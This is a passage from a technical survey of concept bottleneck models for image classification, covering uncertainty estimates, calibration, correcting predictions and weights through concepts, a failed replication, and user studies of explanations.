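where β sets how closely the model must fit the logits.

A PCBM penalizes all concepts at the same rate, but here each concept has its own rate. If concept $k$'s score is off by $\varepsilon_k$, the logit is off by $w_k\varepsilon_k$, so a large weight on an unreliable score makes the explanation unreliable too. Suppose CLIP's similarity is 0.25 for two concepts, one with a match of 0.99 and the other 0.80. Their noise levels are about 0.14 and 0.58, and the penalty rate for the second is 18 times as high.

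The regression also gives a standard deviation for every weight, and Piratla and colleagues rank concepts by weight divided by standard deviation. The regression penalizes squared weights, so no weight becomes exactly zero and the full explanation is not sparse.

Their theoretical argument shows that plain regression can give large weights to nearly irrelevant concepts. Suppose a logit depends only on the direction *u*, and the two available concept vectors are 0.02*u* + 0.98*v* and 0.01*u* + 0.99*v*, where *v* is perpendicular to *u*. Both concepts are nearly irrelevant, yet least squares can reproduce *u* exactly by giving them weights of 99 and −98. U-ACE keeps both weights close to zero. The elastic net in a PCBM would also prevent such extreme weights, so the example is a weaker criticism of PCBMs than of unpenalized regression.

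The group compared U-ACE with TCAV and with two plain linear explanations, modeled on Label-free CBM and PCBM. The PCBM version fits a linear model from CLIP's concept scores to the network's outputs. For a scene classifier with 730 candidate concepts, they measured how far each method's ranking was from one based on human concept labels, and how much that ranking changed between the ADE20k and Pascal images. They expressed each concept's importance as its rank divided by the number of concepts. For an ImageNet classifier with 2,020 candidate concepts, they counted how many of 40 classes had a known misleading feature, such as a door for "doormat", among the top ten concepts.

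| Test | TCAV | Label-free style | PCBM style | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human-label ranking, ADE20k | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Distance from human-label ranking, Pascal | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Change between the two datasets | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Misleading features found, of 40 | not tested | 14 | 22 | 25 |

U-ACE did best on every test, though its lead over the PCBM style was small in the last one. The third row is harder to interpret because even the ranking based on human labels changed by 0.41 between the datasets. U-ACE gives almost no importance to concepts that are rare in the images, which makes its rankings steadier whether or not they are right.

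Like the similarity cut-off in Label-free CBM, the margin of error leaves out CLIP's own mistakes, as the group acknowledges.

### Concepts that vary together

ProbCBM gives every concept a separate distribution, while three later models represent connections between concepts. For example, if a bird's breast is yellow, its belly probably is too.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* scores whole combinations of image *x*, concepts *c* and class *y* with an "energy" that is low when they fit together:

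$$p(c,y\mid x)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-E_{\text{class}}(x,y)-\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c)-\lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y)\big).$$

Three neural networks compute the three energies, and the model predicts by searching for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy. On CUB, it got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for CEM, although their accuracy on individual concepts differed by less than one percentage point.

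That result is probably due largely to CUB's labels, which are identical for all birds of a species. A model that recognises the species can infer all 112 concepts from it, and this one identified the species with 81.2% accuracy. Its $E_{\text{class}}$ also links the image directly to the class, so the concepts are not a strict bottleneck. When users supplied correct concepts, the model's class accuracy was lower than that of an ordinary bottleneck or a CEM.

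Stochastic CBMs, by Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the bottleneck. They give the concept logits η a joint normal distribution, $\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\Sigma(x))$, whose covariance matrix records which concepts rise and fall together. The class predictor is linear and receives only sampled 0s and 1s. If a user establishes the logits of some concepts *S*, the means of the remaining concepts *R* become

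$$\bar\mu_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S-\mu_S).$$

Suppose a user confirms "yellow body" and its logit rises from −0.5 to 1.5. If the logits for "yellow body" and "yellow crown" each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the logit for "yellow crown" rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If it started at −0.2, it reaches 1.4, and the probability of "yellow crown" rises from 45% to about 80%. On CUB, modelling the covariances between concepts did not reduce accuracy (69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a hard model without them), and each correction improved predictions of the other concepts more than in the competing models.

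The size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. CUB's 112 concepts require 6,328 separate entries per image, and the 4,505 concepts of Label-free CBM's ImageNet model would require about ten million.

Park's latent class CBM avoids the matrix. It assumes that images fall into *K* hidden types, such as "black all over", which the model learns without supervision. Within a type the concepts are independent:

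$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\big(1-p_{kj}(x)\big)^{1-c_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of type *k*, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept *j* within that type. Suppose two types are equally likely. Black wings have a probability of 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second, and a black crown has a probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The overall probability of a black crown is then 0.5. If a user confirms the black wings, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the types to 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black crown rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This update is exact, whereas the stochastic model has to approximate its updates.

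After five such confirmations or corrections per image on CUB, the latent class model was 96.9% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for a hard model with independent concepts. On the CIFAR datasets, the stochastic model's accuracy fell after the first few corrections, while the latent class model's kept rising. The latent class model's advantage was largest on CUB, probably again because of the dataset's shared labels. One type learned from CUB consisted of uniformly black birds from three families, including crows, cowbirds and a groove-billed ani.

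### When people are unsure

All these models are trained as if their labels were certain, but the people who labelled CUB were often unsure. They marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the usual version of the dataset omits these marks.

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model receives answers from an unsure user. They used chest x-rays, with uncertain findings set to 0.5, and sums of handwritten digits, to which they could add any amount of uncertainty. Models trained on yes-or-no labels benefited much less from a user's answers when some were uncertain. Training on labels between 0 and 1 restored part of the benefit, but labels too far from 0 or 1 did harm.

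Annotators' real uncertainty is harder to use because somebody has to decide what number "probably" stands for, and Collins and colleagues found that this choice affects performance. CUB also has only one certainty rating for each group of options, so an annotator who can't tell whether a wing is grey or brown cannot record that the doubt is between those two colours. Collins and colleagues therefore collected a new set of labels, CUB-S, in which people gave a probability for each option.

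The annotators' old certainty marks are still informative. In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) asked language models to name the class from a list of concepts, with and without the certainty of each concept. On CUB, with seven to nine candidate species, adding the annotators' marks raised the macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over classes) by 2 to 8 points. For skin lesions, where the concepts and confidences came from trained classifiers, the gain was between 0.25 and 9.1 points.

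The largest gain, 26 points, came from photographs of four kinds of places. Each photograph's list held the ten concepts out of 20 that matched it best, even if they matched poorly, and the "certainty" was a vision-language model's matching score. The scores therefore also indicated which listed concepts were probably absent. A PCBM's predictor already receives such scores, so the CUB and skin-lesion results are better evidence of the value of stating uncertainty.

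### Whether the probabilities match frequencies

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so that concepts predicted at 80% are present 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by probability, compares each group's average probability with the actual frequency, and averages the gaps. If 70 of 100 concepts predicted at about 80% are present, the gap for that group is about ten percentage points.

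Park measured the ECE of concept probabilities on the same test images for several models:

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent concepts | 2.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| CEM | 3.1% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Stochastic CBM, covariance per image | 1.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Latent class CBM | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Modelling concepts together clearly improves calibration, but calibration is measured against the datasets' labels. The CIFAR labels come from CLIP, so a calibrated prediction of 80% means that CLIP would label the concept as present in 80% of such images. On CUB, a calibrated prediction of 90% for "grey tail" means that 90% of such birds belong to a species labelled as having one, even if no tail is visible. Good calibration on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a model can detect when a concept is hidden.

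A PCBM's concept scores are not probabilities, so they must be converted before calibration applies to them. Conformal prediction is a more general tool for the final class. It returns a set of classes with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* builds it into a bottleneck that learns a list of 0s and 1s for each class, marking the concepts an image of that class should show. The distance between an image and a class is the sum of the differences between the image's concept scores and the class's list.

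The method measures the distance from each held-out image to its true class and sets a limit that, for example, 90% of these distances do not exceed. For a new image, it returns every class within that limit. If the limit is 2.0 and three classes are at distances of 1.4, 1.9 and 5.0, it returns the first two. If every class is beyond the limit, it returns an empty set and so gives no answer.

The same procedure works for a PCBM, with one minus the class probability in place of the distance. The guarantee holds on average over all images, and only if new images resemble the held-out ones, so a clinic that buys a new camera has to recalibrate. The guarantee also covers only the class, not the concepts. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies conformal prediction to concepts by calibrating a threshold for accepting the concept labels that a language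 model writes.

### Error bars for a PCBM

Someone who already has a PCBM can put error bars on its weights with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Refit the predictor with the same λ.
3. Repeat this about 200 times.
4. For each weight, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values, and the share of refits in which the weight was not zero.

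With eight concepts, this takes little time. Wong and colleagues needed 33 minutes to compute a full regularization path on CIFAR-10, so 200 paths on a dataset of that size would take more than four days, and it makes sense to refit at a single λ instead. If "four wheels" and "4 wheels" each have a nonzero weight in about half of the refits but their sum barely changes, the sum is the number to report. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero in every refit, so these ranges show how much the weights vary, not how far the penalty has shrunk them.

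To include uncertainty about the concept vectors, one can also resample the concept images and learn new vectors in each round. Agreement between these vectors is only weak evidence that they are reliable. Piratla and colleagues found that repeating the estimation at random measured the uncertainty of concept scores poorly. Vectors can also be similar because they share the same error. For example, if 200 vectors for "striped" are all learned from pictures of zebras, they may all encode grassland.

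Estimating the probability that a concept is visible in an image requires labels. A person marks whether each concept is visible in a few hundred of the task's images, and a logistic regression fitted to these labels converts each concept's score into a probability. The calibration of these probabilities can be tested on other labelled images.

Because the predictor is linear, errors in the scores carry through to the class in a simple way. In the skin-lesion example from the first section, the veil, the streaks and the typical pigment network scored 1.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the "malignant" logit exceeded the "benign" one by 1.0. Suppose these scores have standard errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their weights in the difference are 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

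$$\sqrt{(1.0\times0.5)^2+(0.8\times0.3)^2+(1.0\times0.2)^2}\approx 0.59.$$

One standard error either way gives a difference between 0.41 and 1.59, and a probability of "malignant" between 60% and 83% instead of a single estimate of 73%. If the errors for the veil and the streaks have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because glare affects both, the standard error grows to 0.68 and the probability ranges from 58% to 84%.

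## Correcting a model through its concepts

A user who finds a mistake in a concept bottleneck model can correct either a concept score or a concept weight. Overwriting a wrong concept score changes the prediction only for that image, so the model can make the same mistake on the next one. Changing a concept weight affects every later prediction.

### Correcting a single prediction

Suppose a dermatologist examines the skin lesion from the first section and sees that the supposed blue-whitish veil is only glare. A PCBM has no fixed score for "absent", so she replaces the veil's score of 1.2 with one typical of lesions without a veil, say 0.1. The "malignant" logit falls from 1.6 to 0.5, the "benign" logit stays at 0.6, and the probability of "malignant" drops from 73% to about 48%. The other concept scores stay the same, even if the glare distorted them too.

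Koh and colleagues call this test-time intervention. They simulated the expert by taking the true concept values from the dataset. On knee x-rays, they replaced predicted values with true ones in a fixed order chosen using held-out images, and recomputed the grade after each replacement. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, with grades ranging from 0 to 3.

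Bird concepts were harder to correct because the class predictor in the sequential and joint models takes logits as input, and a concept's true label doesn't specify a logit. The researchers therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training images if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who sees the colour of a wing can label both "red wing" and "black wing". Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The groups were chosen in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question.

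The percentile rule also works for the unbounded scores of a PCBM, except when a concept is rare. If only 2% of the training images show the concept, even the 95th percentile score indicates that it is absent. The median score of a few images known to show the concept would be safer.

Koh and colleagues suspected that this makeshift rule was one reason corrections helped the sequential and joint bird models less than the independent one. They trained another joint model that passes on probabilities, so that a user can enter 0 or 1. It responded better to corrections, but its error before any correction was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the original joint model.

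The simulated expert was also more accurate than a real one. The researchers assumed that people never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike, although they corrected a bird concept only if it was visible in the photograph. The x-ray test was more realistic because most of the true values came from a single radiologist. The researchers took its result as a hint that a radiologist and a model could do better together than either alone, but noted that only a study with people could show this.

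Label-free CBM allows the same kind of correction. Its ImageNet model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, after giving the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero, the average for a standardized score, changed the prediction to "strainer".

### When corrections do not help

Correcting a concept score helps only if the class predictor uses that score in the way the concept's name suggests. Joint training with too little weight on the concept labels can prevent this, as it did in the x-ray model that became slightly worse when it received the true concepts.

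How the predictor was trained also affects how well correction works. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten x-ray concepts, the independent model had the lowest error, although it had done slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. A PCBM's predictor learns from the model's own scores, as in sequential training, so corrected scores may be unlike any in its training data.

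Corrections also helped the x-ray models less when a single linear layer replaced the three-layer class predictor. The two versions had similar task and concept accuracy before the corrections, and the researchers could not explain the difference. One possible explanation is that errors in the predicted concepts hide a linear predictor's poorer fit until someone corrects them. This matters for PCBMs because their predictors are normally linear. But corrections can still work with linear predictors, as they did in the bird models.

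### Corrections on unfamiliar images

An expert's help would be especially valuable on images unlike the training data, such as a noisy x-ray that a person can still read. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of corrections on such images.

In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, each correction replaces a concept's score with a constant. Once a user has corrected every concept, the prediction no longer depends on the image, so the model is as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. In a concept embedding model (CEM), the extra information in the concept vectors remains after a correction, so the prediction still depends on the image. Even with every concept corrected, the CEM was significantly less accurate on images with subtle random noise than on clean ones. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

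Noise in an image can still affect PCBM-h's prediction after a user has corrected every concept score, because the residual predictor still uses the noisy image's embedding. An ordinary PCBM avoids this problem, but it lacks the residual's help when the concept set is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise, MixCEM. It represents each concept by a fixed vector plus a residual that depends on the image, and multiplies the residual by 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of the concept's predicted probability *p*. At a probability of 95% the entropy is 0.29, so the model keeps 71% of the residual, and at 50% the entropy is 1, so it keeps none. Concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images, so the model relies less on the residual there. MixCEM was more accurate than strong competing models on both familiar and unfamiliar images,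 with and without corrections. However, it would still keep most of the residual for an image that makes it confidently wrong about a concept.

Concept labels can also make a model more robust without any correction. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. Koh and colleagues shuffled these pairings in the test images, so robins might appear on grass instead.

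The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottleneck models and 49.6% for the sequential one. This is probably because many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any of them. The protection is only partial, since the joint model misclassified 19.9% of ordinary CUB images. The researchers do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same benefit.

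That benefit came from training the whole network on concept labels, and adding a bottleneck to an already trained network may not provide it. On Waterbirds, another dataset that places CUB birds on new backgrounds, VLG-CBM and the standard network it was compared with both reached 69.83%. Neither model had trained on misleading backgrounds, so this test is not directly comparable to the earlier one.

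### Pruning a concept weight

If a model makes the same mistake repeatedly, changing its weights is more efficient than correcting each prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two simple rules on PCBMs. *Pruning* sets a concept's weight for one class to zero. *Pruning and normalizing* then enlarges the weights that remain:

$$\tilde w_i = w_i\left(1+\frac{\text{sum of the pruned weights}}{\text{sum of the remaining weights}}\right).$$

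The researchers applied both rules only to positive weights. Suppose the class "table" has weights of 1 for "dog", 0.5 for "wood" and 0.5 for "legs". Pruning "dog" gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which halves the total weight from 2 to 1. Normalizing then doubles the remaining weights to give (0, 1, 1), which restores the total to 2. Without this step, a class that loses a large weight would tend to get lower logits than the other classes.

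The test used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. In each of ten scenarios, a PCBM learned to distinguish five classes, one of which was paired with a misleading concept in the training images. For example, every training image of a table also contained a dog, while the test images showed tables with cats. The researchers knew which concept was misleading and pruned it. They compared the result with fine-tuning on images from the test setting, which requires data that users often lack. The table gives average accuracy on the affected class.

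| Model | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalized | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| PCBM-h | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Pruning and normalizing required no new data and achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning. PCBM-h improved less because its residual predictor can still respond to the dog.

The results varied widely across the ten scenarios. For PCBMs, pruning and normalizing raised accuracy by 22 points when cars appeared with cats in the training images and with dogs in the test images, but didn't change accuracy in two other scenarios. Pruning alone lowered accuracy in three scenarios. Most scenarios had only about 50 test images of the affected class, so a single image changes the result by about two points.

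About two thirds of the average PCBM gain came from normalizing. This makes sense if the test images have low scores for "dog", because the pruned weight would then have contributed little. But larger weights on "wood" and "legs" can make the model predict "table" more often, even for images of other things. Accuracy on tables alone would not show this, so an editor should also check the other classes.

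### Letting people choose the edits

A user normally does not know in advance which concept is misleading, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to edit models in nine MetaShift scenarios. For each scenario, the volunteers learned which five classes the model distinguished and which one to improve. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class and chose which to remove. They did not see any accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

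On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of concepts at random, and then with a greedy search that used test data to find the most helpful removals. The table again shows accuracy on the affected class.

| Model | Unedited | Random | Users | Greedy search | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 62.0% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 82.4% |
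| PCBM-h | 64.2% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Random pruning lowered accuracy, so the benefit came from the users' choices, not just from having fewer concepts. All 30 users improved average accuracy over the nine scenarios, and eight users improved it in every scenario. PCBM-h gained almost as much as the PCBM this time, so its residual does not always weaken the effect of an edit.

In the scenario where training beds came with dogs, user pruning raised the PCBM's accuracy on beds from 72.0% to 83.0% and its accuracy over all five classes from 86.0% to 87.8%. With equal numbers of test images per class, the gain on beds alone would have raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points instead of 1.8, so pruning seems to have done little harm to the other classes.

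The study shows what people can do under favourable conditions. The volunteers were machine-learning practitioners and researchers, and the classes were everyday objects such as beds and keyboards. The interface showed them which class needed help, and the instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed unrelated to it. Most people can recognise without expertise that a cat is not part of a keyboard, but it is much harder to judge whether the concept "regular streaks" belongs in a model of skin cancer.

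### A failed replication

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the PCBM experiments. They could generally reproduce the claims that PCBMs preserve accuracy and do not need labelled concept datasets, but not the claim about editing. On MetaShift, accuracy was 86.37% before the edits, 86.39% after pruning and 86.38% after pruning and normalizing. In their user study, pruning lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, compared with 74.1% for random pruning and 74.7% for the greedy search.

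The two groups may have measured different things. An unedited accuracy of 86% is far above the original 65.6%, but close to the original figures for all five classes together. Averaging over all five classes would make any gain look smaller, but a gain of nine points on one of five equally large classes should still raise the overall accuracy by almost two points, not by 0.02. A difference in measurement also would not explain why the users' edits made the model worse.

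Midavaine and colleagues point to missing details and code. The original paper does give two different backbones for the MetaShift experiment, a ResNet-50 in one place and a ResNet-18 in another. Until someone resolves the disagreement, a builder should treat each edit as unproven and test it on held-out images.

### Five edits to an ImageNet model

Label-free CBM used weight edits to fix ordinary mistakes rather than a known bias. Each edit started with a misclassified image whose highest concept scores looked right, which suggested that the weights were at fault. The next step was to choose a concept that was strongly present in the image and fitted the true class better than the predicted one. The edit then raised that concept's weight for the true class by Δ*w* and lowered its weight for the wrong class by the same amount.

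If the wrong class leads by Δ*a* and the concept's score is $s_j$, the true class will win by a margin *m* when

$$\Delta w = \frac{\Delta a + m}{2 s_j}.$$

If the lead is 0.6, the score is 2 and the margin is 0.2, each weight has to change by 0.8/4 = 0.2. In one case, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so the editors changed the weights on the concept "made of rope or string".

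Five such edits raised accuracy on the 50,000 validation images from 71.98% to 72.02%. They corrected 38 wrong predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The overall gain is tiny because the edits changed only ten of the final layer's 4.5 million weights. On the 500 images of the ten classes involved, accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points.

Even this result is probably optimistic, because the editors appear to have used the same validation images to select beneficial edits and to measure the gain. A fair test would need images that were not used to find or choose the edits.

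### What an edit leaves behind

Pruning a concept does not remove the information it represents if other concept vectors overlap with it. For example, suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0), "pet" has the vector (1, 1), and each has a weight of 1 towards "table". Adding one "dog" vector to an embedding raises the "dog" score by 1 and the "pet" score by 0.5, so the logit for "table" rises by 1.5. With "dog" pruned, it still rises by 0.5.

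After pruning "dog", the same change still raises the logit by 0.5. Normalizing then doubles the weight of "pet", which raises the effect to 1.0. Two thirds of the influence of "dog" therefore remains, even though its weight is zero. An editor can detect this by computing the slope of the logit along the "dog" vector, as in the section on weights, and can then prune related concepts until the slope is close to zero.

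Deleting the "dog" concept and refitting the predictor on the same images may not help. If every training image of a table also contains a dog, any concept that detects dogs still helps predict "table", and weight can move from "dog" to "pet" or "leash".

Enouen and Galhotra combine removal with a different kind of retraining in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025). An expert looks at an explanation of each concept and decides whether to keep or remove the concept. Their method, CBDebug, converts these decisions into extra labels for individual training images, then uses the labels to counteract the bias during retraining and to create additional training examples. On datasets with known misleading cues, it did significantly better than earlier retraining methods, both for post-hoc concept bottlenecks and for PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical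 image patches.

In CBDebug, the expert's judgment of a concept applies to the whole task, so the method does not directly handle a concept such as "dog" that may be misleading for "table" but essential for another class. PCBM pruning handles such cases because it changes a concept's weight for one class at a time.

*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers a faster way than full retraining to delete concepts from models trained on concept labels. It approximates the retrained model using influence functions, which estimate how a model's parameters would change if the training data changed. The method first sets the deleted concept's parameters to zero, which keeps the number of parameters constant during the calculation, and then removes them. The result still approximates a model trained on the same images, so its predictions could presumably rely on other concepts in place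 of the deleted one. The speedup matters less for a PCBM, because only the final layer needs refitting.

The same difficulty arises when the unwanted information is a sensitive attribute such as gender. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports that removing concepts that act as proxies for such an attribute can make a model fairer. But deciding which to remove is complicated, partly because of leakage and correlations between features.

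The paper also reports results for a filter that keeps only the *k* highest concept scores for each image. This filter reduced bias much better than sparse weights did. With sparse weights, a model using 804 concepts per class performed nearly as well as an ordinary network, but performance fell to about 12% with 31 concepts per class. With the filter set to *k* = 1,000, the model performed almost as well as an ordinary classifier built on CLIP and amplified the bias in the data less. However, an explanation with 1,000 active concepts is hardly readable, so the filter gives up much of the reason for using a bottleneck.

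### How people rate the explanations

Editing by hand assumes that people can understand the concepts and judge the explanations. Label-free CBM tested this on Mechanical Turk with its ImageNet model. In the first task, workers saw the ten validation images that scored highest for a concept and rated how well its name matched them, from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each of the 4,505 concepts. The average rating was 3.91, compared with 3.65 for individual backbone neurons named by an automatic method. Four of the researchers also rated a sample without knowing which model each item came from. They gave lower ratings overall but also rated the bottleneck higher, with an average of 3.66 compared with 3.30 for the neurons.

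The highest-scoring images are the easiest cases. If all ten pictures for "beak" show birds, a worker will probably agree with the name, even if the score is just as high for birds whose beaks are hidden.

In the second task, workers compared two explanations of the same correct prediction, each listing the five concepts that contributed most. They found Label-free CBM's explanation more reasonable than the standard network's in 64.2% of comparisons, and more reasonable than that of the network's sparse version in 65.2%. Excluding workers who gave inconsistent answers raised these figures to 74.4% and 78.8%.

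A third comparison tested Label-free CBM against a version with a dense final layer. Workers showed almost no preference, even though the five listed concepts often account for 60% to 70% of a sparse model's decision and only a few percent of a dense model's. The ratings therefore measure how plausible an explanation looks, and a plausible explanation can omit nearly everything that determined the model's decision.

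The VLG-CBM paper reports a similar comparison, with 200 images and three workers per image for each rival model. On a scale where 3 means equally good, VLG-CBM's explanations scored 3.33 against Label-free CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. These advantages are modest, and the same doubt about plausibility applies.

Concepts that a network discovers for itself can also get poor names. Byrman et al. (2025), in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that many active units of a DN-CBM did not match their assigned concepts. They developed a better way to align units and names. Participants in a user study found the resulting concepts significantly more interpretable, though the model became slightly less accurate.

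### Whether people make better decisions

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether concepts help people reach the right answer. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people classified photographs of two similar types of sparrow, using visible features such as "striped chest".

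The models resembled PCBMs. Each had a frozen backbone, a separate SVM for each of six concepts and a linear class predictor, although the SVMs were nonlinear and the predictor had learned from true concept labels. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. The researchers assigned participants to one of four kinds of support:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
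|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of AI support than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without support. Neither was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the predicted class.

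Participants generally used the controls sensibly. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. On sparrows, they were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% of the time when they had not. On emails, changing concepts made no difference to their accuracy.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly higher than the class-only group's 79% (p = .049). This is the main evidence that interacting with concepts is better than only seeing the model's answer, but it is weak because the exclusion breaks the random assignment. People who use the controls may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion did not improve the results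 for emails.

Seeing concepts may have helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. The sparrow experiment found no significant difference of this kind between the randomly assigned groups.

Concepts did not increase trust in the model. In both experiments, participants who changed at least one concept agreed less than the class-only group that the system could outperform a novice. This may be a reasonable reaction to seeing the model get concepts wrong.

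Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and users interact with them. Their study cannot separate the effects of these conditions, because its two tasks differ in many ways. The sparrow test was also easier than most real uses, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

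There is even less evidence about experts. According to Bogani and colleagues, Furby and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck in 2025 with people who had expertise in dermatology, but had no comparison group that worked alone or saw only the predicted class. The study therefore cannot show whether any benefit came from the concepts, from being able to correct them, or from having a second opinion.
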